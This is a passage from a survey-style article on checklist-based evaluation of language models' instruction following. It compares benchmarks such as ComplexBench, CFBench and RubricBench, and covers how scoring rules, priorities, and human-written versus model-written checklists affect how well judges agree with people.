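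The rule also can't raise a score, so the hotel reviews without a summary still get 5 of 8. Dropping the two items about the summary's length and content whenever there is no summary would change this to 5 of 6. But then a model that wrote a summary with the wrong length and sentiment would get 6 of 8, which is lower than if it had written none. ComplexBench's repeated penalty at least avoids rewarding a model for leaving out the summary.

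### Code checks, judges and human preferences

ComplexBench uses a judge for open-ended items and code for checks such as word counts. Some word limits apply to only part of an answer, which code may not be able to identify. For instance, one instruction asks for an example of no more than 200 words and then a rebuttal of about 500. To check the first limit, a model copies out the example, and the code counts the words in that passage.

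Wen and colleagues tested this on 200 instructions with answers from five models. Code could check 17% of the items. On those, the combined method matched human verdicts 95.4% of the time, versus 82.0% for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 judging alone. Across all items, agreement rose less, from 85.6% to 87.8%.

People also compared 500 pairs of answers, choosing the one that better followed the instruction and was of higher quality, or calling a tie. The checklist scores matched 57.4% of these choices when dependencies between requirements were ignored and 61.4% when they were included. GPT-4's overall grades from 1 to 10 matched 51.2%.

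Accounting for dependencies brought a net improvement of 20 pairs out of 500. This improvement could only come from instructions with a Chain or Selection, which make up 59% of the benchmark. If the sample had the same mix, the gain on those instructions was about seven percentage points. This is encouraging, but the paper reports no significance test, and nearly four in ten choices still differed from the scores.

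The result also differs from that of Huynh and colleagues, whose judges agreed with experts slightly more when they gave overall grades than when they used checklists. This could be because ComplexBench's instructions are more complicated, because its graders were told to put the instruction's requirements ahead of length, or because code helped grade some of its items.

When requirements depend on each other, a single grading error can lower the score by several points. On open-ended items, the judge disagreed with people about one time in seven. If it wrongly decides that a good refund reply followed the wrong branch, the score falls from 3 of 3 to 0 of 3, whereas without dependencies it would fall only to 2 of 3. Someone using this method should probably check the verdicts on branch items first.

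The model scores are now out of date. The same version of GPT-4 led the 15 models with a DRFR of 0.800, scoring 0.881 on And instructions but 0.626 on those that combined Chains and Selections at three or more levels. One of the tests is still a good idea. Wen and colleagues grouped instructions that differed only in the condition, and a model passed a group only if it met every item in every version. A model that apologises to every customer would do well on refund requests but fail a group that also included a message from a happy customer. GPT-4 passed only 14.9% of the groups with nested conditions.

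When GPT-3.5 was given the instructions one step at a time, its score fell from 0.682 to 0.652, perhaps because early mistakes carried over. Splitting a request may therefore not help the model answering it, even if it helps a grader.

### Requirements inside part of an answer

A requirement may apply to only one part of an answer. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a financial report whose executive summary must contain a "Highlights" subsection, which must be a single sentence mentioning "YoY" (year on year). A flat check looks for "YoY" anywhere in the report, so it can pass even when there is no executive summary.

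IFHierBench has 600 prompts, 150 at each nesting depth from 0 (no nesting) to 3. Code does all the checking. For each requirement, it finds the relevant part of the answer and tests only that part. If it can't find the part, the requirement fails, along with every requirement nested inside it. So if the user asks for a news brief in JSON (a data format that programs can read) and the model leaves out a bracket, every requirement on the headline and bullet points fails too, even though a person could still read that text.

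GPT-5.5 did best of the seven models tested, though newer models have since overtaken it.

| GPT-5.5 on IFHierBench | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with every requirement met | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Requirements met | 95.2% | 59.8% | 59.7% | 66.9% |

Mao and Chen conclude that models get much worse as nesting deepens. The results support this for the first step, from no nesting to one level, where both the share of requirements met and the share of prompts completed fall. The evidence is weaker after that, because GPT-5.5 met a larger share of requirements at depth 3 than at depth 1 but completed fewer prompts. This pattern would be expected if deeper prompts simply contain more requirements, and the paper's sample prompts suggest that they do. The depth 0 sample asks only for a poem in lowercase, while the depth 3 sample has at least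 six requirements. Some of the fall at the first step may also come from the scoring rule, since failing one outer requirement can cause several others to be counted as failed.

List length also explains an odd result for Gemini 3 Flash, which fully met 33.2% of the prompts but only 24.1% of the requirements. At every depth, its share of requirements met was higher than its share of prompts fully met. The order reverses in the total only because the deeper prompts, where Gemini did worst, have more requirements and so count for more when requirements are pooled. Mao and Chen instead attribute the result to whole structures failing at once.

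Deep nesting is uncommon in practice. Among 606 prompts from real software projects that specified a format, 68% had at least one nested level but only 4% had three or more, whereas a quarter of the benchmark is at depth 3. Its prompts come from templates, and some are strange. The depth 3 sample asks for a riddle about the word "key" in a JSON object with a target audience, which must contain exactly three different "Sources", the second in lowercase. None of the 35 requirement types checks whether the answer does the basic task, so an answer with the right structure but no riddle would pass.

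A checklist may miss parts of a request even when it records how the requirements are related. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CCR-Bench* that existing benchmarks treat a complex request as a sum of atomic requirements, although content and format often can't be separated and real tasks involve planning and decisions along the way. For 70 of their 174 tasks, including flight bookings and customer service, the model has to call software tools in the right order. In the realistic scenarios, a script checks whether the final state is the intended one. This works for a flight booking, where the customer mainly cares about having the right ticket, but it is harder to apply to a letter or report, which has no final state for a script to check.

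### Primary and secondary requirements in CFBench

Conditions determine which requirements apply, but some of those may matter far more than others. CFBench, by Zhang and colleagues, labels each requirement as primary or secondary. Its 1,000 requests average 4.24 requirements each, of which 1.84 are primary.

The benchmark reports three satisfaction scores. Two are the mean of shares and the all-must-pass score from the first section. The third, the priority score, gives an answer 0 if it fails any primary item. Otherwise, let $A$ be the share of secondary items met. The answer passes if

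$$0.5 + 0.5A > 0.8$$

which means that it must meet more than 60% of the secondary items. The benchmark score is the share of answers that pass.

The three scores can rank the same answers differently. In the hotel example, suppose being about hotels is the only primary requirement and the other seven are secondary. One model writes ten reviews of a restaurant and a summary, meeting all seven secondary requirements. Another writes hotel reviews, but one review and the summary are too long.

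| Answer | Share of items met | All-must-pass | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless restaurant reviews | 7/8 = 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Hotel reviews with two length errors | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

The restaurant reviews rank first by the share of items passed. They tie with the hotel reviews when every item must pass. The hotel reviews rank first by the priority score, which matches how nearly any hotel owner would rank them.

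The choice of score can also change how real models rank. Zhang and colleagues report that, among 2024 models, GPT-4 Turbo was slightly ahead of ERNIE-4-Turbo by share of items (85.3% to 85.1%) and by all-must-pass (58.1% to 56.1%), but behind it by priority score (67.2% to 69.0%). These scores are now of historical interest only.

The cut-off lets an answer miss one secondary item out of three, or two out of six, but none if there are only one or two. For those short lists, the priority score is the same as all-must-pass. Because the formula allows more failures on longer lists, the priority score would not fall steadily as requests get longer, whatever users thought. This casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' inference, which they draw from that pattern, that users become more tolerant of minor failures when there are many requirements.

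### Who decided what was primary

Models proposed requests, answers and checklists, and nine trained annotators revised them with help from experts, so the priorities don't come from the people who wrote the original requests. Three annotators reviewed each sample independently and agreed 94% of the time, but that figure covers the requests, answers and criteria together, so it doesn't measure how often they agreed that a particular item was primary. The 0.8 cut-off came from users' average satisfaction with a set of answers, though Zhang and colleagues don't report how many users they asked.

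To test the priority score, three experts graded one small model's answers to 100 requests. GPT-4o's priority scores agreed with the experts' grades with a kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.60 when GPT-4o graded the answers directly. This supports checklist grading with priorities, but the paper gives no such figure for the other two scores, so the improvement may come mostly from the checklist rather than the priorities. The same experts had also reviewed the checklists, which may have brought their grades closer to the checklist scores. They were also judging answers to other people's requests, so agreement with them is only indirect evidence of what the users wanted.

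One of CFBench's examples shows how much the labels can matter. A user wants an overview of the 2024 shooting of Donald Trump, with the cause in JSON, the process in three sentences and a short poem at the end summarising the event. CFBench labels two of the eight items primary, those on the subject and the main parts of the overview, and the other six secondary. An answer can therefore pass without using JSON or including the poem, even if the user needed the JSON for a program or the poem for a class.

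### Whether priorities and dependencies defeat the purpose of a checklist

People use checklists partly to keep a grader's personal taste out of the score. Dependencies and priorities arguably bring some of it back, because someone has to decide that the JSON is secondary, that meeting 61% of the secondary items is enough but 60% isn't, and that a missing song cancels any credit for the comments. Each decision can change which answer wins, and a reader who sees only the final percentage won't notice any of them.

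The usual reply is that equal weights are also a choice. In the hotel example, they make starting each review with the word "CUSTOMER" as important as the reviews being about hotels. They also give the summary three eighths of the score because the author wrote three items about it. If the author had combined these into one item, the summary would have counted for one sixth. The weights in a flat list therefore depend on how finely the author happened to split each requirement, which is a worse basis than a considered opinion about what matters.

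Choosing between partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring involves just as much discretion. In *CIFE* (2025), which tests whether models follow developers' requirements when writing code, strong models scored over 90% with partial credit but only 39% to 66% when they had to meet every requirement.

The objection is much weaker against conditions than against priorities. In the refund request, the user wrote "if" and "otherwise", so keeping them requires hardly any discretion, and dropping them changes what the user asked for. Chains are less clear, because "first" and "then" may give only an order, as in the Mona Lisa request, and the checklist writer has to judge whether the second part is useful without the first. Users often leave priorities out of the request. When they do, they are still the best people to set them, and could mark the essential items in a minute or so.

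In most benchmarks, nobody can ask the user which requirements matter most, but the author can set priorities before seeing any answers and publish them with the scores. The same standard then applies to every answer. An overall grade can't guarantee this, because a grader may care about length in one answer and tone in the next. Other people can also recalculate the results with different priorities. If two models swap ranks when the JSON requirement becomes primary, the results don't establish which model is better.

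## RubricBench: checklists written by models and by people

Writing a checklist takes an expert's time, and adding conditions and priorities takes more. Developers increasingly leave the job to a language model, often the same one that will judge the answers. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a judge picked the better of two answers 22 to 28 percentage points more often when it used a checklist written by people than when it used one it had written itself. Part of that gap probably comes from the choice of answer pairs and the instructions the models received.

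### What the prompts ask for

Prompts for writing checklists differ most in whether the model may go beyond the wording of the request. For *XIFBench*, a benchmark of requests in six languages, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instruct GPT-4o to use only the explicit wording and add nothing. In their example, the user wants Fermat's Last Theorem explained as an interview with a renowned mathematician, using a FAQ template and no more than three sentences. The five checklist items check whether the answer explains the theorem, has the interview setting, uses the template, is concise, and stays within three sentences. No item covers whether the explanation is correct, so whether an error counts against the answer depends on how strictly the judge reads "explain".

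Two annotators checked the lists for 60 of these requests. They found that 99.8% of the items were explicit in the request, 95.9% of the items were atomic, and 93.3% of the lists were complete. But they counted a list as complete if it covered everything the user had stated. For example, if a user asks which colour goes best with teal, the annotators had to reject an item asking why. So GPT-4o can reliably copy out stated requirements, but the check didn't test whether it notices unstated ones.

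Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *DecIF*, a method for producing training data. Their prompt calls for checks of factual accuracy, logical consistency and "any other explicit or implicit conditions", but their example includes only explicit conditions. For a four-line poem about spring, the items are whether the answer is a four-line poem and whether it is about spring. They kept an answer for training only if it met every item, and a model trained on 10,000 examples without this filter scored 0.6 to 3.6 points lower on four benchmarks. The lists evidently caught some bad answers, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the implicit items.

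*DIALEVAL* sorts the items into content, format, style, logic and number, and tells the judge to be stricter about some types than others. If the answer must include the value 42, "approximately 42" passes as content but fails as a number. The prompt also requires items to be indivisible and independent, but the paper's main example breaks this rule. In it, a user asks the model to put a sentence into the third person and says the model "can paraphrase it or expand it" to improve the style. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote four items, recorded that two of them depended on others, and turned the permission to paraphrase into a requirement. GPT-4 changed the pronouns correctly and kept the meaning, but scored only 0.5.

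The system's scores were still closer to the InFoBench experts' scores than those of InFoBench's own GPT-based evaluator were, with an accuracy of 90.4% compared with 86.9%. Accuracy means one minus the average difference between two scores, so an answer that gets 50% from both the experts and the system counts as perfect agreement, even if the two scores reflect different faults.

### Splitting items that too many answers meet

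*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method, recursive rubric decomposition, which uses sample answers to find items that are too broad.

A model first reads the request and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and drafts a list. If more than two of the eight answers meet an item, the model splits it into narrower ones. For instance, if all eight hotel questionnaires meet an item on whether they would help guests write reviews, the model might replace it with items about particular prompts for the guest. The model then drops any item that favours an answer by the much weaker Llama 3 8B over one by GPT-4o, and any item that largely repeats another. The process stops after about 15 rejected proposals. On average, the lists grow from 7.4 items to about 20.

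The last step sets the weights. Let $w$ be the weights, $\mu$ the average strength with which each item points to the better answer, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the items' errors. In slightly simplified form, Shen and colleagues show that

$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}\right)$$

so a larger fraction means a lower ceiling on the error rate. Suppose four equally weighted items each have a strength of 0.2 and an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the fraction is 0.8²/4, or 0.16. If they always err together, it is 0.8²/16, or 0.04, which is what a single item would give. Asking the same question four times adds nothing.

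Calculating $\mu$ requires knowing which answers are better, but unlabelled answers are enough to estimate $\Sigma$. Shen and colleagues therefore set the weights to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, which reduces the influence of positively correlated items. Two items with a correlation of 0.8, both uncorrelated with the rest of the list, would each get a weight of about 0.75 instead of 1.

They tested the method on two sets of paired answers. JudgeBench has difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, and PPE has preferences from users of a public chatbot site.

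| Correct choices with GPT-4o as judge | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| List written from the request alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| List written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| After splitting and filtering, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| After splitting and filtering, correlation-based weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Checklists written from the request alone did worse than guessing on JudgeBench. Ties may explain some of this, since the method selects an answer only if it scores strictly higher than the other.

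Most of the improvement on JudgeBench came from seeing sample answers. These questions usually have a right answer, and the samples may have included it. This would explain why the full method reached 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone but only 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. PPE is a better test of whether a list captures what people want. On PPE, a list written with sample answers still did slightly worse than no list, and the judge improved only after the splitting and filtering.

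### The same judges with self-written and human checklists

RubricBench has 1,147 pairs of answers. Zhang and colleagues took them from existing collections of preferences, looking for pairs that would be hard to judge. A pair could qualify because the request had several requirements, some perhaps unstated, or because the rejected answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted or more confident in tone. It could also qualify for reasoning errors that the final answer didn't reveal.

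Nine expert annotators worked on the checklists. For each request, two of them independently wrote items without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the lists, keeping what the two agreed on. Annotators were asked to list essential conditions, including ones the user had not stated. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks and accessible routes. Most lists have four to six items.

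Each judge then chose between the answers with no checklist, with one it had written from the request, and with the human one.

| Correct choices | Human list | Self-written list | Human minus self-written | No checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3% | 58.0% | 27.3 | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 27.1 | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7% | 56.4% | 28.3 | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2% | 59.3% | 24.9 | 56.9% |
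| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 28.3 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 22.1 | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 40.2% |

Every judge except DeepSeek gained only 1.6 to 6.5 points from writing its own list, compared with having none. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested GPT-5.4 on the same pairs and found no benefit, with 61.1% correct without a list and 60.3% with its own. In their test with GPT-OSS-120B as judge, recursive rubric decomposition reached 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% from lists the judge wrote in one go, so the gains that Shen and colleagues found don't carry over to every set of answers.

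More computation didn't close the gap either. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of samples from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57%. Having the models revise their lists changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. With just two randomly chosen human-written items, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%.

Revision may fail partly because models are bad at recognising a sound list. Aich, Qi and colleagues (*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, 2026) damaged expert-written checklists in eight known ways, such as deleting or merging items, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault or say there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time, but it recognised only 18% of the undamaged lists as sound. A model that makes this mistake will keep revising lists that have nothing wrong with them.

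People also did badly with model-written lists. On 100 of the RubricBench pairs, two annotators chose correctly 92% of the time with the human lists but only 61% with lists written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% with the human lists and 54% with its own. So at least part of the problem must be the model-written lists themselves, not just how models apply them. It would help to know how accurate the annotators were without a list. If they would have scored 90%, the human lists barely helped them and the Gemini lists made them much worse.

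### An impossible program and a missing interest rate

Zhang and colleagues present two cases in which the checklists led to opposite verdicts. In one, a user requests generic Java code to convert SQL queries (a standard way of requesting data) into queries for the database MongoDB, and wants it "to handle all the cases". The human list requires the answer to acknowledge that covering all cases is unrealistic, define which queries it supports, and implement those. The model's list is based on a literal reading of "all cases". It also requires a particular software library and programming pattern, neither of which the user mentioned.

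One answer offers a partial converter and claims it handles everything. The other explains that a converter for everything isn't feasible and proposes one for a limited set of queries. The second answer scores higher on the human-written checklist because it is honest about its scope, but lower on the model-written checklist because it is incomplete.

This example may be less clear-cut than it looks. The same request also appears among the paper's examples of judges' mistakes, where neither answer works. One doesn't compile, and the other leaves the conversion as comments in the code. If those are the same two answers, neither might be much use to a programmer.

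The other request reads, in full, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The user gives no interest rate. The human list requires the answer to point out that information is missing, ask for it, and avoid a specific calculation based on guesses. The model's list requires correct arithmetic under whatever assumptions the answer makes. An answer that only asks for the rate passes the human list and fails the model's, while one that assumes 3% and calculates the savings does the reverse.

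The missing rate matters because a single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in 30 years at 3% a year, but to about 519,000 at 5%. The user might also mean yearly deposits, or savings on a loan. Still, the human list seems too strict. An answer that gave both figures, said they were only illustrations and asked for the real rate would arguably help more than a question alone. It would fail the item against calculating from guesses, which would be a false fail caused by an expert's list.

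In both cases, the preferred answer does not do what the user literally asked. A model that turns each phrase of the request into a checklist item can handle an unstated requirement like the walking tour's rest breaks by adding an item to the end of its list. But if a request is impossible or lacks information, the items already on the list are wrong, so the model would have to check whether the request makes sense before writing any.

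Harmful requests raise the same problem, and the results there were the worst. Gemini 3 Flash judged only 25% to 29% of the safety pairs correctly when it used lists from three automatic methods, compared with 89% to 91% when it used human lists. In one example, a user asks for a graphic description of a real singer's headless body, and the model's list requires the gory details, while the human list requires a refusal.

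### Items the models missed and items they added

Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists item by item, using five published generators. They measured recall, the share of human-written items that at least one model-written item matched. They call a model-written item that matched no human-written item a "hallucination".

| Generator | Items per list | Recall of human items | "Hallucinated" items |
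|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

Long lists covered more of the human items but also contained repeated items. About four of OpenRubric's 15 items matched something on the human list, but those four covered only two or three of the five items on a typical human list. The sample checklist in OpenRubric's prompt also contains repeats. It is for a request for five bullet points on the benefits of hydration, and it lists the number of points, the topic and the ban on brand names twice each, once as requirements and once as pitfalls.

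CheckEval had the highest recall, probably because it starts from general criteria that people wrote. But DeepSeek, acting as judge, chose correctly only 53.8% of the time with CheckEval's lists, compared with 57.8% with OpenRubric's. Including more of the human items evidently doesn't help enough if the judge also has to apply ten others.

"Hallucination" is a misleading name for those other items, because they can be valid requirements. Two items match only if they accept and reject essentially the same answers. Suppose a human item checks whether each hotel review begins with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number, and a model writes one item for the word and another for the number. Each of the model's items accepts answers that the human item rejects, so neither should count as a match. The model then gets no credit for recall and two hallucinations, although its items are more atomic and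 together check the same thing. A valid requirement also counts as a hallucination if the annotators didn't think of it or left it out as inessential.

In RubricBench, Claude 4.5 Haiku also rated individual items from 1 to 5 for how necessary they were to the request, with 1 meaning irrelevant or invented. It gave a 1 to 17.9% of model-written items and 10.1% of human-written ones, and the average ratings were close, at 3.68 for model-written items and 3.83 for human-written ones. A model's ratings aren't very strong evidence here, because the question is whether models can identify what is necessary. But they do suggest that most of the unmatched items were reasonable to ask about, and that the models' main failure was leaving out the few items that decided which answer was better.

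The matching is also imprecise. A model did it, and its verdicts agreed with those of human experts on 79% of 200 items.

### Mistakes with a human checklist

Even with the human lists, the judges chose wrongly on 15% to 27% of the pairs. Some of these were plain errors. One user needed a replacement for a function that places planets at random in a three-dimensional space, and the list required a complete version that could be used in the program without changes. The judge marked one answer as failing this requirement but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. It could do this because, after going through the items, it wrote a general justification for its choice instead of adding up its verdicts. This allowed its own preferences to affect the result.

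Zhang and colleagues blame the judge for other mistakes that seem to come from the checklist or the scoring rule. In one case, the user wanted a screenplay about a real quarterback from the National Football League. One answer was a screenplay about an invented quarterback. The other wasn't a screenplay, and it named a real quarterback but put him in college football. The judge chose the first because it met four of the five items. Zhang and colleagues object that the quarterback's name was essential, but a judge using an unweighted checklist is supposed to count items.

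In another case, both answers to a question about hydration met every item on the list. The judge had to choose one, so it decided which gave healthier advice. A list of essential conditions will often produce such ties between competent answers, as the short lists in InFoBench did.

### Selected pairs and different instructions

The 22 to 28 points apply to pairs that Zhang and colleagues chose because they were likely to mislead a judge. Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek did worse than chance, as one would expect if they tend to prefer long, well-formatted answers and the benchmark favours pairs in which such an answer is worse. A short list of essentials keeps a judge's attention away from length and formatting. On pairs that don't mislead a judge in this way, human lists would have fewer errors to correct.

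Sun and colleagues' results on three general benchmarks give some idea of what happens with pairs that were chosen less selectively. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a checklist, so even a perfect list could add only 13 points, and it averaged 78.5% with its own lists. Self-written lists can therefore lower accuracy on ordinary pairs, even though they helped slightly on RubricBench. They also raised accuracy on precise instruction following, from 67.5% to 70.2%, presumably because the requirements in that category are mostly stated explicitly.

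The people and the models also had different instructions. Under their guidelines, the annotators had to infer requirements from the context, with safety among the areas to consider. Judging by the scores, the self-written lists in the main comparison came from OpenRubric's prompt, which describes the task as checking whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives". The prompt mentions implicit constraints, but its examples are answering every sub-question and keeping to the context. Nothing in it suggests that the right answer might be a refusal or a question. A model that follows this prompt will write a list much like the one for the SQL converter.

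An earlier result suggests that the instructions given to checklist writers matter a good deal. When Furuhashi and colleagues compared lists for InFoBench, the model's extra items often covered unstated requirements, because Qin and colleagues' experts had deliberately kept to stated ones. Giving a model the annotators' full guidelines, including the examples, could show how much of RubricBench's gap comes from ability. The comparison would still favour the people, because their lists went through two independent drafts and a senior reviewer.

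Human-written checklists aren't a perfect standard. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written checklists gave more weight to the less essential items. But GPT-5.5, playing a panel of five experts, decided which items were essential, and it may have been wrong about some of those lists.

### Criteria learned from preferences

The human checklists and the preferences in RubricBench may also reflect the same standard. The annotators wrote their items without seeing the answers, so they can't have tailored them to the winner. But the benchmark favours pairs in which substance should matter more than presentation, and the annotators had instructions to list only substantive requirements. If the people who originally chose between the answers had similar priorities, the checklists would predict their choices well, whether or not other users would agree.

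Sun and colleagues tested something close to this by having a system learn its criteria from preferences. A model proposed criteria that distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one in 36,591 preference examples, nearly all of them used for training. The system then learned which criteria to apply to which requests and how much weight to give each, concentrating on answer pairs it got wrong or only just right. It picks six criteria for each new request without seeing the answers.

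With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, these criteria reached 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% for the human lists. So a model can nearly match the human lists if it first learns what people preferred in other cases. When Sun and colleagues weighted the same six criteria equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%, only about five points above the self-written lists. Most of the advantage therefore came from the weights, which reflected how much each criterion mattered to the people who had made the choices.

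The training examples came from HelpSteer3, which also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed examples with overlapping text, but the system could still learn the habits of the people who rated answers for HelpSteer3, so the result is weaker evidence about what users in general want.

The learned criteria differed from the human lists in more than wording, though. On 26.8% of the pairs, exactly one of the two methods was right. Both were wrong on only 42 of the 1,147 pairs, compared with about 33 expected if their errors were completely unrelated. This low number also suggests that few of the preferences are mislabelled, because both methods would usually get a mislabelled pair wrong.

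Two of the disagreements show what each method lacked. In one, a user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human list rewarded complete information, so it favoured a long reply with topics the user hadn't asked for. The learned criteria correctly favoured a short reply that kept to the message. In the other, a user asked for a polished version of a Chinese self-introduction for graduate school. The learned criteria favoured four neat bullet points of advice on improving it. The human list favoured the answer that rewrote the introduction, because one item checked whether the answer was a revised self-introduction and not an analysis.

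## EvalGen and rubric clarification: criteria that change during grading

Writing a checklist before seeing any answers, as RubricBench's annotators did, works only if people can say in advance what a good answer needs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes nine practitioners who often couldn't do this. Most changed their criteria while grading, and several went back to change earlier grades.

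### Choosing checks that match a user's grades

The nine were trying out EvalGen, a tool for developers who run one prompt on many inputs, such as a prompt that turns customer reviews into product descriptions. The developer needs a single checklist for all the outputs. GPT-4 proposes yes/no criteria based on the prompt, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check, either as code or as instructions for a judge. Meanwhile, the developer gives outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches those grades.

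Let $C$ be the share of bad outputs that fail at least one check, and $F$ the share of good outputs that do. $F$ is therefore the rate of false fails under all-must-pass scoring. EvalGen combines the two as

$$\text{Alignment} = \frac{2\,C\,(1-F)}{C + (1-F)}$$

which is high only if the checks catch most bad outputs and spare most good ones.

A thumbs down applies to the whole output, so it is a crude measure of whether any one check works. If a developer rejects a product description for being too long, an accurate check for web links will still pass it and appear to have missed a bad output. Four of the nine participants asked to grade each criterion separately.

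Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without human input. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the 51 good ones. On 84 summaries of medical consultations, the tools tied, and each missed 18 of the 27 bad summaries. The product result suggests that having a person choose the criteria helps. However, the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and also graded the outputs, so the criteria were likely to fit the grades.

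### What the practitioners changed

In the user study, GPT-3.5 was instructed to list up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of checks. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggestions matched what they wanted.

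Even so, five of them wanted new criteria once they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. Another wasn't sure whether the model was allowed to list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

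Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria partly by grading. The paper concludes that nobody can completely settle the criteria beforehand, but observing nine people for 40 minutes can't establish that. Most of them were working with a prompt someone else had written, so they may have been less sure what they wanted than with their own. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting to what the model did, and a different model would behave differently.

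The two kinds of drift have different consequences. Adding a criterion for an unforeseen fault fills a gap in the checklist. Relaxing "all proper nouns" to "most" might correct a criterion that was too strict, or it might lower the standard to what GPT-3.5 could manage. In the second case, a better model that listed only proper nouns would score no higher on that criterion. The study did not independently measure which version of the criterion was better.

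Some apparent drift may also be ordinary inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), Zhang, Wang and Chen had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of the overall ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical scores. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the change could be distinguished from noise. But the importance of qualities such as originality and clarity to the overall rating stayed stable, so people can apply a standard unevenly without changing their minds about what matters. The participants had to use eight qualities supplied to them, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have thought of new ones.

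### Writing the list before or after seeing answers

The main reason to write a checklist from the request alone is that people can adjust a standard to suit an answer they already prefer. *Constructed Criteria*, an article on job discrimination, reports three studies in which participants assigned men and women to stereotypically male or female jobs. Participants decided that the job required whatever credentials the candidate of the preferred gender happened to have, even though they didn't see the men and women as having different strengths. When they committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

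Hiring is only an analogy, and many people who grade AI answers don't care which model wins, but a company comparing its own model with a rival's does. If only its own model's hotel questionnaire asks about breakfast, the company could easily decide that every good questionnaire should.

However, writing the list first doesn't guarantee a common standard. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three trained graders each wrote checklists for ten questions about business cases. They had an expert's solution but hadn't yet seen the model's answer. The lists averaged 10.7 items, and two graders' lists for the same question differed in length by 3.6 items on average. When the graders applied their own lists, fewer than half of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and one answer's scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

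The argument for seeing answers before finalising a checklist is that no author can foresee everything answers will contain. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The checklist has one item, which is whether the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers mention it and get full marks, although one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Rezaei and colleagues therefore have a model compare pairs of answers and turn the differences into new items, which might reward the first addition or penalise the second.

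The first addition is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. An item that rewarded it would penalise answers that leave out the false claim. The method risks this because Rezaei and colleagues tell the model to base every new item on one of the answers and not on its own knowledge. But comparing answers can also expose tricks that few authors would anticipate, such as describing the advice in an answer as "the most relevant", which leads the judge to believe it is.

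*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares the two approaches on InFoBench's requests. In one, a model wrote the checklist from the request alone. In the other, the model first saw answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. The researchers rated both kinds of checklist for 50 easy requests, and GPT-4o rated them for all 500.

| Rating of model-written lists | Researchers, request only | Researchers, after seeing answers | GPT-4o, request only | GPT-4o, after seeing answers |
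|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from the request | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Atomic | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Chosen as the better list | 38.0% | 56.0% | 40.6% | 51.2% |

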